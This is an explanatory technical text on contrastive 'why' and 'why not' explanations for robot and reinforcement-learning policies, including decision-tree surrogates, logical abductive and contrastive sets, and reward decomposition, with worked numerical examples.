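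A why-not answer can be true and still mislead. One sample answer from the study is that two robots did not remove an obstacle because the first did not detect it and the second did not detect it. A reader might conclude that detection by either robot would have been enough, but in the study's running example, clearing an obstacle takes both ground vehicles. The answer correctly describes what was missing but omits that both robots had to detect the obstacle.

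*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) presents a later version for robots that act without central control. It still uses Quine-McCluskey, but its answers can include uncertain conditions. If the record doesn't show whether task B has to come before task C, the answer is that B "may" need to be done first. For "when" questions about nine robots with seven tasks, the new method gave 9 definite conditions and 2 possible ones, while an adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method gave 54. In a study of 21 people, the new answers led to significantly more correct predictions for all three types of question.

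That comparison is weaker evidence about the original method than it seems, because Hayes and Shah designed the method for one robot. The researchers produced the baseline by running it on each robot separately and pooling the results, which is bound to give long answers. The new method also works less well on large problems. For four robots in a warehouse with 19 tasks, it listed 153 possible conditions and no definite ones. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) also used Hayes and Shah's technique as the text baseline for PolicyExplainer, which answers such questions with pictures.

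### When is not why

The most serious objection is that the method shows only what the agent does, not why. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) make this argument in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, although they call the work pioneering. The method finds predicates that tend to occur together with an action, but it doesn't give the agent's motive, which for a learning agent would involve rewards or the states that the action leads to. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed answers about expected consequences instead. They also expected the lists of predicates and actions to become hard to follow in larger problems, and the 54 conditions above suggest that they were right.

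The objection matters more for a Q-learning agent than for a hand-coded controller. If a programmer wrote "if a part is detected, inspect it", then the detection triggers the inspection, and an answer that names the detection is a proper factual explanation. The programmer may have had further reasons, but they aren't in the robot. A Q-learning agent chooses its action by comparing Q-values, and the predicates may play no part in that choice. The delivery agent might avoid a square because it once lost reward there. If that square is also the only one next to a window, a predicate such as "I am next to a window" would match the agent's behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

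Why-not answers have the same weakness. "I had not detected a part" correctly implies that the hand-coded robot would have inspected if it had detected one. But "I was next to a window" implies that the delivery agent would have entered the square if the window had been bricked up, which is false. The log alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone would have to change the condition and see what the robot does.

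The answers also describe what the robot usually does more than what it did on a given occasion. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) points out that the replies in Boggess and colleagues' 2022 system look like explanations of a particular event but describe likely paths. This matters when the event was unusual. If the robot normally inspects in its present state but once failed to, there may be no predicate that differs between that occasion and the usual ones, and the summary will have averaged away the failure the person is asking about.

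The same assessment calls those explanations reliable because they come directly from the module that produces the behaviour. This seems too generous, since Boggess and colleagues write that their method does not depend on the inner workings of the learning algorithm and needs only samples of what the robots did. Samples can show that a summary matches past behaviour, but not that it describes the cause.

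### A robot that reports its own reasons

A robot can explain its choices better if its designers build it to choose for reasons that people understand. SemaFORR is a controller that steers a robot through buildings without a map, learning the layout from its sensors as it goes. In *WHY*, Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017) added a program of the same name that can explain why the robot chose an action, why it passed over another one, and how confident it is in the choice.

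SemaFORR decides using small procedures called Advisors, each representing one consideration. The first group consists of strict rules. Victory steers the robot toward the target when the way is clear, AvoidWalls vetoes moves that come too close to an obstacle, and NotOpposite vetoes turning back to the last direction. If these rules don't settle the matter, a second group of Advisors scores each remaining action from 0 to 10. Greedy, for example, favors actions that bring the robot close to the target, and Explorer favors those that take it somewhere unfamiliar. The robot takes the action with the highest total.

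A why-not question about a vetoed action is easy to answer. WHY names the action and gives the reason of the Advisor that vetoed it. If the action merely lost on points, WHY compares the scores that each Advisor gave to the foil and to the chosen action. Some Advisors use the whole scale and others don't, so the program first converts the scores to a common scale:

t = (score for this action − the Advisor's average score) / standard deviation of the Advisor's scores

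It then subtracts the foil's t from the chosen action's t. It includes an Advisor in the answer only if the difference is greater than 1 or less than −1.

The paper's example has four Advisors and four possible actions. The robot picks action 4, which has a total of 22, and someone asks why it didn't take action 2, which has a total of 19.

| Advisor | What it wants | Score for action 2 | Score for action 4 | Difference in score | Difference in t |
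|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | get close to the target | 1 | 10 | +9 | +1.92 |
| ElbowRoom | stay away from obstacles | 8 | 10 | +2 | +0.44 |
| Convey | use well-travelled areas | 0 | 2 | +2 | +0.45 |
| Explorer | go somewhere new | 10 | 0 | −10 | −2.22 |
| Total | | 19 | 22 | +3 | |

Only Greedy and Explorer pass the test. WHY's answer is that the robot thought about action 2 because it would let them go somewhere new, but felt slightly more strongly about action 4 because it gets them closer to the target. The answer includes "slightly" because of the small gap between the two totals, which WHY also converts to a common scale.

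This is a full contrastive explanation because it names both the fact and the foil and gives the considerations that the robot actually weighed on each side. But it leaves out the ones that decided the choice. Greedy favoured action 4 by 9 points and Explorer favoured action 2 by 10, so with only those two, the robot would have chosen action 2. ElbowRoom and Convey changed the result by adding 2 points each for action 4, and the reply mentions neither. The email sorter had the same problem with many weak words.

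If someone asks how sure the robot is about action 4, WHY replies that it isn't sure because its reasons conflict. But WHY measures agreement using only the action's total score. Even if all four Advisors had agreed completely and scored the action at 5.5, the total would still be 22 and WHY would report the same conflict.

Korpan and colleagues tested WHY in a simulation of an office floor measuring 60 by 90 metres. The robot made 107,902 decisions while travelling to 230 destinations. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds per explanation on average and produced about 124,000 different answers to the why-not question. Its language scored at roughly the level of a schoolbook for eleven- or twelve-year-olds on a standard readability formula. The researchers left tests with people for later. They chose the cut-offs between phrases such as "slightly more" and "much more" after looking through thousands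 of decisions, and they describe these cut-offs as ad hoc.

The choice of foils is also narrow. SemaFORR alternates between choosing how far to move forward and choosing how far to turn. When it is choosing a forward move, its Advisors don't score any turns, so it has nothing to compare if its companion asks why it didn't turn left. People who walk with a robot are more likely to wonder about the route than about the next half metre. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) presents Why-Plan, a program that answers questions about the route. It assumes that the person would have taken the shortest path, compares that with the robot's plan, and can reply that the robot's way may be somewhat longer but is much less crowded. The person doesn't have to state a foil, but the answer is irrelevant if they had another route in mind. *Plan Explanations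 that Exploit a Cognitive Spatial Model* (Korpan and Epstein, 2021) describes a later version in which the robot draws up several plans and explains its choice among them, so the foils are routes it actually considered.

WHY's answers are trustworthy because the Advisors make the decisions. The 2017 paper suggests that WHY could also accompany other robot controllers. SemaFORR would run alongside the other controller, and WHY would explain that controller's action by citing any Advisors that supported it. Its answers would read the same, but they would be justifications in Miller's sense, because the Advisors would have had no part in the choice.

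## How does a decision tree answer, and when is its answer the smallest correct one?

Like SemaFORR's Advisors, a decision tree can make a robot's decisions as well as explain them. It is a branching series of tests, each comparing one feature of the state with a threshold. Each result determines the next test, until the path reaches a leaf, which gives the action. The tests along the path are the reason for the action, and anyone who understands the features can read them.

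Sometimes the tree is the policy itself: the robot acts by running through the tree's tests, so whatever a person reads in the tree is true of the robot. In other cases the tree is a surrogate, which imitates a policy that people can't read, and its explanations are true only where the tree and the policy agree.

### A tree that acts

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to learn a tree policy by trial and error. The tree starts as a single leaf that covers every state. Each leaf holds a Q-value for every action, which the agent updates as in ordinary Q-learning. For each leaf, the program also keeps a list of tests that could split it in two and estimates the Q-values each half would have.

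Suppose the best action in a leaf has a Q-value of 5, and a new test would split the leaf in two. The best action in the left part would still be worth 5, but a different action would be worth 9 in the right part. If a quarter of the agent's visits to this leaf fall in the right part, the gain is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 1 per visit. If the agent spends half its time in this leaf, the gain for the whole policy is 0.5. The program adds the test only if this gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls slowly while the tree stays the same and returns to its starting value after each addition, which keeps the tree from growing for small gains.

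Roth and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They compared it with an older method, which adds a test whenever a leaf's Q-values seem to mix two different situations, even if the same action is best in both. Each row is an average of ten trials.

| Method | Nodes in the tree | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 194 | −75.7 |
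| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20 | −18.6 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

A tree with seven nodes has three tests and four leaves. One of the ten seven-node trees failed to learn a good policy. The other nine averaged a reward of −18.8, so using a small tree reduced reward very little when training succeeded. This result may make small trees look more capable than they are, because the navigation task was simple and a harder one could need far more than three tests.

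Roth and colleagues assume, but did not test, that people find smaller trees easier to understand. They cite an early chess program whose explanation was a decision tree so complex that chess experts had trouble following it. Each test in a tree was added because it raised the expected reward, but the path through even a small tree doesn't show what the agent stood to gain or lose.

### A tree that imitates

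PolicyExplainer, the system that answers questions with pictures, fits a decision tree to a policy that an agent has already learned. Mishra and colleagues list every state with the action that the policy takes in it, and the program fits the tree to the whole list. Each state consists of features that people can understand, such as a taxi's row and column.

Programmers usually limit how far a tree grows, because a tree that fits its examples exactly does badly on new ones. Here the list is meant to contain every state, leaving no new examples, so Mishra and colleagues deliberately let the tree fit the list exactly. They then use the tree to answer three questions.

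- **"Why did you do this?"** The program follows the current state's path to its leaf and reports the conditions on the way. If the path tests a feature twice, the program merges the results, so that "row at least 1" and "row below 3" become "row 1 or 2".
- **"Why did you do this instead of that?"** The program looks for the nearest state in which the policy takes the foil action. It then shows two rules, one from the current state's path and one from the path of the state it found.
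- **"When do you do this?"** The program finds all the leaves that give the action and shows the rules for the three that cover the most states.

PolicyExplainer's why-not answers, unlike Hayes and Shah's, give a rule for the fact as well as one for the foil, but the person has to find the difference between the two rules. The interface helps by drawing each rule as a coloured line across the features, and ten students in a small study found this easier to follow than text.

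### The robot that carried one box at a time

In one of the three tasks, called StackBot, a robot collects two boxes from a four-by-four grid and takes them to a goal. It has room for both boxes but learned to carry one at a time. Mishra and colleagues describe how a fictional user named Gary finds this out.

Gary sees the robot, already holding one box, reach the square with the second box and move east without picking it up. He asks why it moved east instead. The rule for moving east includes the condition that the robot has room for one more box, meaning it is holding one. The rule for picking up a box requires room for two, meaning the robot's hands are empty.

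This suggests that the robot never holds two boxes, but the second rule came from a single nearby state, and the robot might behave differently elsewhere. So Gary asks when it picks up boxes. The answer shows pickups only when the robot is holding nothing, and he concludes that this is always true. He is correct, but an answer of this form can't always support such a conclusion. If four or more leaves led to a pickup, one that the program didn't show could contain an exception.

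Neither answer explains why the robot learned to carry one box at a time. PolicyExplainer also displays Q-values, and picking up the second box had a slightly lower value than moving east. This explains the choice, but not why the value was lower. The robot earned 350 for a delivery and lost 1 for each step. If delivering both boxes together earned the 350 only once, two trips would earn more than one. Or the robot's Q-values, which came from a simple weighted sum of features, may have been slightly wrong. The tree would look the same in either case, so an engineer couldn't tell from it whether to fix the reward or the estimates.

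### How faithful is the tree?

Mishra and colleagues report a fidelity of at least 99% in each of their three tasks. In one task, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The standard version of this task has 500 states, so a tree with 99% fidelity could give the wrong action in five of them. The program can catch these errors by comparing the tree's action with the policy's before it answers, but it would then have to report that it has no explanation for that state.

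If the list of states is complete and the tree matches the policy in every one, any statement about which changes would alter the tree's action is also true of the policy. This improves on explanations from a log, which couldn't separate the effect of the square that the delivery agent avoided from the effect of the window next to it. A complete list also contains that square without the window, if the features allow it, so the tree must separate the two effects.

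The third task, choosing drugs for HIV patients, doesn't meet this condition. A patient's state consists of six measurements, such as the amount of free virus, and each can take any value in a range. Since no list could include every state, Mishra and colleagues kept the 568 they judged most important. The tree's fidelity on those states is weak evidence of its fidelity for a patient whose measurements fall between them, and a tree that has memorised its examples is least reliable there.

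When a complete list is impossible, a program can fit a tree to answer a single question instead. To build a local foil tree, the program makes up variations on the case and labels each by whether the model gives the foil. It fits a small tree to those labels, then compares the path of the original case with the path to a nearby foil leaf. The tree has to be accurate only near one case and for one foil, but its accuracy still depends on whether the made-up variations resemble cases that could occur.

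### Nearest by what measure?

PolicyExplainer's why-not answers also depend on what counts as the nearest state. It uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between features. Suppose the taxi program stores the passenger's stop as a number from 0 to 3, and the passenger is at stop 0. The policy takes the foil action in two other states. In one, the taxi is two squares further along, at a distance of 2. In the other, the passenger is at stop 3, at a distance of 3. The program therefore explains the choice by the taxi's position. But the stop numbers are only labels. With a different numbering, the second state could have been at a distance of 1, and the program would have explained the choice by the passenger's stop.

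Measurements in different units cause a similar problem. Unless someone rescales them, the feature with the largest numbers dominates the distance, whether or not it matters to the patient.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) fixes the problem with labels and doesn't use a surrogate. It measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences between their ordinary numbers, plus 1 for each label that differs. The program runs the policy on the current state, then on every state one step away, then two steps away, and so on. The nearest states where the policy gives a different action are the answer to "why not something else?". Since every action comes from the policy itself, the answers have none of a surrogate's errors.

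The program also reports the robustness region, meaning all the states it can reach from the current one, a step at a time, without the action changing. In the taxi task, Elashkin and Grumberg examined a state where the taxi and the passenger were at the same stop. The trained policy picked up the passenger, and the region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy drove north there, and any change to the state changed its action.

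This helps identify decisions that a small change would alter, but the size of the region doesn't show whether a decision is good. A taxi should pick up a passenger only where there is one, so the small region was a sign of skill. Elashkin and Grumberg call a region of two states in a different navigation task brittle, and they may be right, but that depends on what the task requires.

The method answers "why not something else?" rather than "why not west?" because it stops exploring wherever the action changes. To find the nearest state in which the taxi goes west, it would have to keep exploring past states with other actions. People also still choose the features. If they describe the taxi's position by its distance from each stop instead of by row and column, moving one square changes several features at once, so a different state may be nearest.

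### Guarantees and flips

Logicians avoid some of these choices by asking only which features have to change, not how far. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines exactly what counts as an answer to each question.

An abductive explanation answers "why?" with a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation, in the logical sense, answers "why not something else?" with a set of features that can change the output if their values change while all other features stay the same. Both sets are minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from them without losing the property that defines them. The usual meaning of "contrastive explanation" is broader, so "contrastive set" is a clearer name for the logical kind.

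Ignatiev and colleagues use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip an article.

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | (not tested) | (not tested) | skip |
| short | new | (not tested) | read |
| short | follow-up | known | read |
| short | follow-up | unknown | skip |

The tree predicts "read" for a short follow-up by a known author. The path has three conditions, and a program like PolicyExplainer would report all of them. But the tree also predicts "read" for short articles by known authors in new threads, so length and author are enough to guarantee the prediction. Neither is enough alone, because the person skips long articles by known authors and some short ones by unknown authors. The abductive explanation is therefore "short, and by a known author".

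Changing the length to long makes the prediction "skip", and so does changing the author to unknown. Changing the thread does not affect the prediction. So there are two contrastive sets, one containing only length and the other only author.

PolicyExplainer's method would not reliably produce these answers. Two states in which the person skips the article are equally close to this one, so the program would have to pick one. The person asking would then learn about the length or the author, but probably not that either would have been enough.

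For a long follow-up by an unknown author, the tree predicts "skip" after testing only the length, and "long" is an abductive explanation. Someone given that explanation might shorten the article and find that the prediction is still "skip", because "a follow-up by an unknown author" is a second abductive explanation, which guarantees "skip" at any length. The path doesn't show the second explanation. To get the article read, the author has to shorten it and either start a new thread or become known. The contrastive sets are therefore {length, thread} and {length, author}.

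### Why each kind of answer determines the other

In both cases, the contrastive sets follow from the abductive explanations. To change the output, we have to break every guarantee, because any one left intact would preserve it. The long article has two guarantees, one that uses length and one that uses thread and author. Breaking both requires changing the length and either the thread or the author, which gives the two contrastive sets.

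We can also derive the abductive explanations from the contrastive ones. To guarantee the output, we must fix at least one feature from every contrastive set; otherwise, changing the features in that set could change the output. For the long article, the contrastive sets are {length, thread} and {length, author}. We can cover both by fixing length alone or by fixing thread and author together, and these are the two abductive explanations.

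A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each set. Ignatiev and colleagues build on Raymond Reiter's 1987 result about diagnosing faults in machines to prove that the abductive explanations of any prediction are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive sets, and vice versa. Therefore, if changing a single feature would flip the output, that feature appears in every complete answer to "why?". For the short article, changing either the length or the author alone flips the prediction, so any complete reason has to mention both.

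An explanation is minimal here if no feature can be removed from it, even if another explanation has fewer features. The long article has two minimal abductive explanations, one with a single feature and one with two. Someone who asks for the shortest reason would get only "long", which is true but leaves out the other obstacle.

### When the question names a foil

"Why not something else?" and "why not skip?" are the same question when the tree has only two possible predictions, but they can differ when it has three. The relation between the two kinds of answer then no longer holds. Suppose the tree saves short follow-ups by unknown authors for later instead of skipping them. For the short follow-up by a known author, the answer to "why read rather than skip?" is now the length alone. If we treated that as the only contrastive set, the matching reason for "read" would be "because it is short".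 But a short article might also be saved for later, so its length guarantees only that the person won't skip it.

Ignatiev and colleagues give a procedure for named foils. The program lets every feature vary and confirms that the foil is possible. It then sets each feature back to its actual value in turn, unless that would make the foil impossible. The features that it can't set back are the answer. With the original tree and "skip" as the foil, the program can set back the thread and then the author, because the person also skips long articles by known authors. Only the length remains. If the program starts with the length, only the author remains. The order in which a programmer listed the features therefore determines which of the two correct answers the user sees.

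In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) give the foil its own part of the answer, alongside a part for the fact and a part that both share. They look for the answer with the fewest terms in total. They define one version of the problem for comparing two actual cases, which is close to what Miller called the bi-factual question, and others for a single case with a hypothetical alternative.

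One of their examples is a large white bird with webbed feet and a pouch under its beak. A classifier labels any bird with a pouch a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if the bird has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. When someone asks why the bird is a pelican and not a seagull, there are two reasonable ways to find the smallest answer:

- **Smallest change to the bird:** without the pouch, and if it were small, it would be a seagull. This changes two features and relies on the white body and webbed feet that the bird already has.
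- **Shortest pair of reasons:** it is a pelican because it has a pouch, and a bird with no pouch, a small body and a grey wing would be a seagull. This changes three features, since the actual bird has no grey wing, but it takes fewer words to give a complete reason for "seagull".

The first answer suits someone who wants to know how close this bird was to being a seagull, while the second suits someone learning to tell the two species apart. Geibinger and colleagues show that the first kind of answer reduces to the contrastive set with the fewest features when the case is fully described and the foil is "not the fact".

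### When no answer can meet every demand

Another difficulty arises when features have more than two values, because a contrastive set lists features that can be changed to alter the output but not the new values that would alter it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, consider such answers useless to a person unless any new value would work. They define nine properties that a good answer might have and prove which of them are compatible.

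One example is a program that suggests an outing for a friend. It suggests the beach on hot days. It suggests the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it suggests the cinema.

On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the program suggests the mountains. If the day were hot or freezing instead, the suggestion would be different. Amgoud and Cooper call the mild weather a necessary reason, meaning a part of the actual case that can't be replaced without changing the answer. One short statement therefore covers every possible replacement.

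On a freezing day with a friend who likes reading, the program suggests the cinema, but neither feature, nor the two together, gives a reason that would alter the suggestion however it was changed. A hot day or a friend who likes skiing would alone change the suggestion, but a mild day or a friend who likes climbing wouldn't. If both features change, a mild day with a friend who likes skiing still leads to the cinema. So no method can always give an answer, build it only from parts of the actual case, and guarantee that any change to those parts will alter the output.

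Most methods give up the second demand. They name new values that would change the output, such as "if your friend liked skiing, it would be the mountains". Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce answers of this type. Such an answer always exists, but it holds only for the case at hand, since on a mild day a friend who liked skiing would still be going to the cinema.

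Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, suit people better because they are shorter. Their basis is psychological research showing that people prefer concise explanations, not a test of the different types. Someone who wants a particular outcome may prefer the longer answer, since "if it were not mild" could lead to either the beach or the cinema.

### What exact answers cost

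Exact answers take little computation for a single tree. To find the contrastive sets, a program goes through every leaf with a different output and lists the features that would have to change to reach it. It then drops any list that contains every feature in another list. For the long follow-up by an unknown author, the two "read" leaves give {length, thread} and {length, author}, the two sets found above.

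To find an abductive explanation, the program starts with the conditions on the path and tries removing each in turn. It leaves a condition out if no leaf with a different output becomes reachable. Each attempt takes one pass through the leaves. Finding the abductive explanation with the fewest features is harder because it requires finding the smallest hitting set, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that.

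Explanations take more computation when a model combines many trees. Ignatiev and colleagues tested boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small trees, so no single leaf determines the output. They translated each model into logic and used a solver to check whether a set of features guaranteed the result. With 50 small trees per class, finding every abductive explanation and contrastive set for one case took between 0.1 and 17 seconds on average, depending on the data. The slowest case took more than three minutes.

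The slowest data set, a collection of German credit records, also had the most answers. A typical case had 59 abductive explanations and 67 contrastive sets, all correct and with nothing superfluous in them. Someone still has to choose which to show an applicant, and there is no logical reason to prefer one that mentions savings to one that mentions the length of the loan.

A full list can be more useful to an engineer. Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones, then looked for single pixels that could flip the result. For one real "6", many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels there, and the model had learned to use them as a cue.

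Exact answers are harder still to find for neural networks, which have no leaves to list. Amgoud and Cooper prove that finding most types of counterfactual is NP-hard for a classifier written as an arbitrary logical formula, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A neural network can compute any such formula, with one unit for each "and", "or" and "not", so finding exact answers for networks is at least as hard. Geibinger and colleagues' paired answers are harder again. They show that several of their problems belong to a class that most computer scientists believe would remain difficult even if a program could solve NP problems instantly.

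STACHE runs the policy instead of analysing it with logic, but the number of states to try still grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the change. The taxi has four features and at most a few hundred states to try. An image of 784 pixels, each with 16 shades, has up to 1,568 neighbours one step away and about 1.2 million two steps away. Searching this way for a smallest change that involves ten pixels would be infeasible, so methods for neural networks usually use an approximate search.

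## How can an agent answer by comparing what two actions would lead to?

STACHE can find the nearest state in which a taxi's policy would act differently, but not what the taxi can expect to gain from its present action. A consequence answer shows this by comparing what follows from the fact with what would follow from the foil. Saulières (2026) writes in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that changed-input answers like STACHE's are under-represented in research on learning agents.

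In this made-up example, a robot comes to a fork on the way to its goal. It earns a reward of 10 for arriving, loses 0.1 for every step, and loses another 2 for each step on ice. Its battery sometimes dies on the way, so it doesn't always reach the goal by either route. The table shows how often the robot expects each event on each route and how much reward that adds or subtracts, without discounting.

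| | Reward each time | Times, left | Times, right | Worth, left | Worth, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (arriving) | +10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7 | 8 |
| Hazard (a step on ice) | −2 | 0.5 | 3 | −1 | −6 |
| Time (any step) | −0.1 | 30 | 10 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 3 | 1 |

The totals are the Q-values, and the robot goes left because that action has the higher one. If someone asks why it didn't go right, "3 is more than 1" is a correct answer, but it doesn't mention the ice.

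### When the model of the task is known

The earliest of these methods explained Markov decision processes whose probabilities and rewards were known in advance, so a program could compute the best policy instead of learning it by trial and error.

Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, in *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, describe an assistant that trains power-plant operators. The plant's state has four variables: the pressure in a water drum, the flow of steam out, the flow of water in, and the power generated. When a trainee departs from the best plan, the assistant shows the right action, the reason for it, and a diagram highlighting the variable that matters most. For example, it tells the trainee to close the feed-water valve because the plant is generating no power.

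An expert wrote the first explanations. In an experiment with ten people, those who had received the explanations did significantly better when they later faced similar emergencies without the assistant's help. But writing them took the expert a lot of time, so the researchers looked for a way to pick the relevant variable automatically. Their program changes one variable at a time and records how much the state's value (the total future reward under the best policy) can change. It picks the variable that produces the widest range of values. If several tie, it prefers the one whose changes would most often alter the best action.

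The program chose the same variable as the expert in all ten test cases. In *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues (2008) compared each of the two rules with an expert's choices in 30 states. They found strong agreement in general and preferred the rule based on value.

That rule can still pick a variable that doesn't affect the choice. Suppose a nearly flat battery would lower the value of the robot's state from 3 to −2, but left would still be the better route. If the ice melted, left would be worth 4 and right 7, so the robot would go right and the state's value would rise from 3 to 7. The rule selects the battery because it can change the state's value by 5 and the ice can change it by only 4, even though only the ice affects which way the robot goes. The tie-break would have selected the ice, but the program uses it only when there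 is a tie.

Neither rule uses information about the action's effects. The assistant fills in the valve's purpose from a hand-written store of facts, so it can tell a trainee the effect of leaving the valve open only if someone has written that effect down.

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) explains an action by its long-term consequences, using the same multiplication as the table above. For each kind of situation, a program multiplies the number of times the agent should expect to meet it by its reward, counting later visits for less if the task discounts them. These products add up to the value of the action. An explanation lists just enough of them to prove that the recommended action is the best. The total must still exceed the value of every other action when the program assumes the lowest possible reward for everything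 left out.

For the robot, this gives a slightly odd result. On the left route, it expects to spend 29.5 of its 30 steps off the ice. The explanation has to include those steps, because leaving them out would mean counting them as steps on the ice, which would subtract 59 from the total. It also has to include the goal, which adds 7. With both included, the left route's total is at least 3, which is more than the right route's 1. So the explanation is that left keeps the robot off the ice for about 29.5 steps and reaches the goal about 0.7 times. This proves that left is better, even though right reaches the goal more often.

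Khan and his colleagues tried the method on two tasks. One program advised students on which pairs of elective courses to take over three terms, using probabilities estimated from the records of 14,000 undergraduates. The other prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands, with explanations meant for their carers. The explanations were short in both tasks. Those for the course adviser needed one item in 134 states and two in the other 48, and those for the handwashing program needed between two and six of a possible 19. The course adviser's explanations were longer when the decision was closer. On average, the second-best action was worth 46% of the best when one item was enough, and 81% when two were needed.

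The wording hides some of the difference between actions. One answer recommended a pair of courses because it would lead to completing all six electives by the final term "about 0.86 times", as high as any other action. The program describes an action as higher than the others only if its figure is at least twice the next one, so a student whose second choice scored 0.5 would still read that the recommended pair was "as high as" the alternatives.

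In a study with 37 students, 59% of responses rated the explanation understandable without further information. Students initially disagreed with 26 of 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. They repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to show the same items for both actions. For the robot, it would show 29.5 steps off the ice for left and 7 for right. Most of that gap arises because the left route is longer, so the comparison makes left look safer than it is. The program selects the items before the person specifies a foil.

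### Acting out the user's suggestion

People also ask about foils that last for more than one step. van der Waa and colleagues use the example of an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, past a forest, some traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, rather than right until it meets a wall and then up. The program turns this foil into a second policy and simulates it. The policy comes from a new set of Q-values:

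Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t holds the agent's learned values, and Q_I adds a bonus for the actions in the question. The program learns Q_I in simulation by giving extra reward whenever the agent does what the user suggested. It multiplies that extra reward by a weight:

w = e^(−(d/σ)²)

Here d is the distance between the simulated state and the current one, and σ controls how quickly the bonus fades. If σ is 2, the weight is 1 in the current state, 0.78 one square away, 0.37 two squares away and almost zero six squares away.

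Suppose the learned values favour up over right by 1 in every square, the bonus for right starts at 2, and the agent ignores bonuses it could collect later. In the first square, the agent chooses right. One square along, the bonus has shrunk to 1.56, which is still more than 1, so it chooses right again. Two squares along, the bonus is 0.74, and the agent goes back to choosing up.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite produce this behaviour. It bases the extra reward on the foil action's immediate reward minus the learned action's. If the foil's immediate reward is lower, the difference is negative and would steer the agent away from the foil, so the subtraction should presumably be reversed. The formula also contains a factor that becomes zero in the most short-sighted setting, even though the agent is meant to follow the user's suggestion most closely in that setting.

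Next, the program simulates both policies with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model may come with the task, or the program may learn it separately. Classifiers then translate each path into terms a person understands, such as "next to a wall". They also identify outcomes, such as "in the forest" or "at the goal", which the developer can mark as good or bad. Finally, the program removes whatever the two paths have in common.

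If the learned path leads through the forest to the goal, and the foil path leads through the forest to the monster, the explanation omits the forest because both paths pass through it. The answer is that the agent's route reaches the goal and the user's route meets the monster. Only the fuller of the paper's two versions gives this answer. The simpler one reports only outcomes of the learned path, so it would mention the goal but not the monster, even if the monster were the reason for the decision.

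Comparing lists of outcomes also ignores how often each outcome occurs. If one route crosses a single forest square and the other crosses ten, "in the forest" appears on both lists and drops out. If the program follows only the most likely path, rare events never reach the lists. Suppose the monster has a 10% chance of catching the agent at each step of the foil route. Escape is the most likely result at every step, so the simulated agent arrives safely, but over ten steps the chance of being caught is about 65%. The agent's Q-values include this risk, so the answer would omit the reason for the agent's choice. The paper allows for keeping all the branches with their probabilities, but the program would then need a way to summarize them for the user.

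The 82 participants in a pilot survey tended to prefer sample answers about a whole policy to answers about a single action, which is a reason to consider foils that span several steps.

### Should the program do what the user said?

In the example with the fading bonus, the user had asked about going right as far as the wall, but the simulated agent turned upward after two steps. Such departures can happen because the bonus fades, or because the agent still uses its learned Q-values when choosing actions, so a large expected loss can outweigh the bonus. If the program lets the agent look ahead to later bonuses, the agent may also skip the suggested action now to take it more often later.

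Van der Waa and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because the simulation still uses the agent's own way of choosing actions. This seems right for questions about a single action, since someone who asks "why didn't you turn right here?" probably wants to know what would happen if the robot turned right and then carried on sensibly. The foil's Q-value is also based on taking that action and then carrying on sensibly.

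For questions about a route, the same freedom to depart from the user's suggestion can make the answer misleading. Suppose the user's route crosses a trap, which is why the agent avoids it. If the penalty for the trap outweighs the bonus, the simulated agent walks around the trap and reaches the goal. The user then wrongly concludes that the suggested route would have worked, when it would have ended in the trap. A program could avoid this by making the agent take the exact actions the user named before returning control to the learned policy. If it lets the agent depart from the suggestion, it should at least tell the user where.

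### Splitting the reward

Reward decomposition doesn't simulate anything. In the method of Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The types add up to the overall Q-value, so a program can compare two actions type by type. For the robot at the fork, subtracting right from left gives:

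- **goal:** 7 − 8 = −1
- **hazard:** −1 − (−6) = +5
- **time:** −3 − (−1) = −2

Left wins by 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. With three reward types, a person can read the whole list, but some tasks have many more. In the video game Dota 2, for example, a learning agent's reward had over ten types. Juozapaitis and her colleagues therefore define a shorter answer.

The program adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 1 + 2 = 3. It then looks for the smallest set of advantages whose total is greater. The hazard gain of 5 is enough by itself, so the explanation is that the robot went left to avoid the ice.

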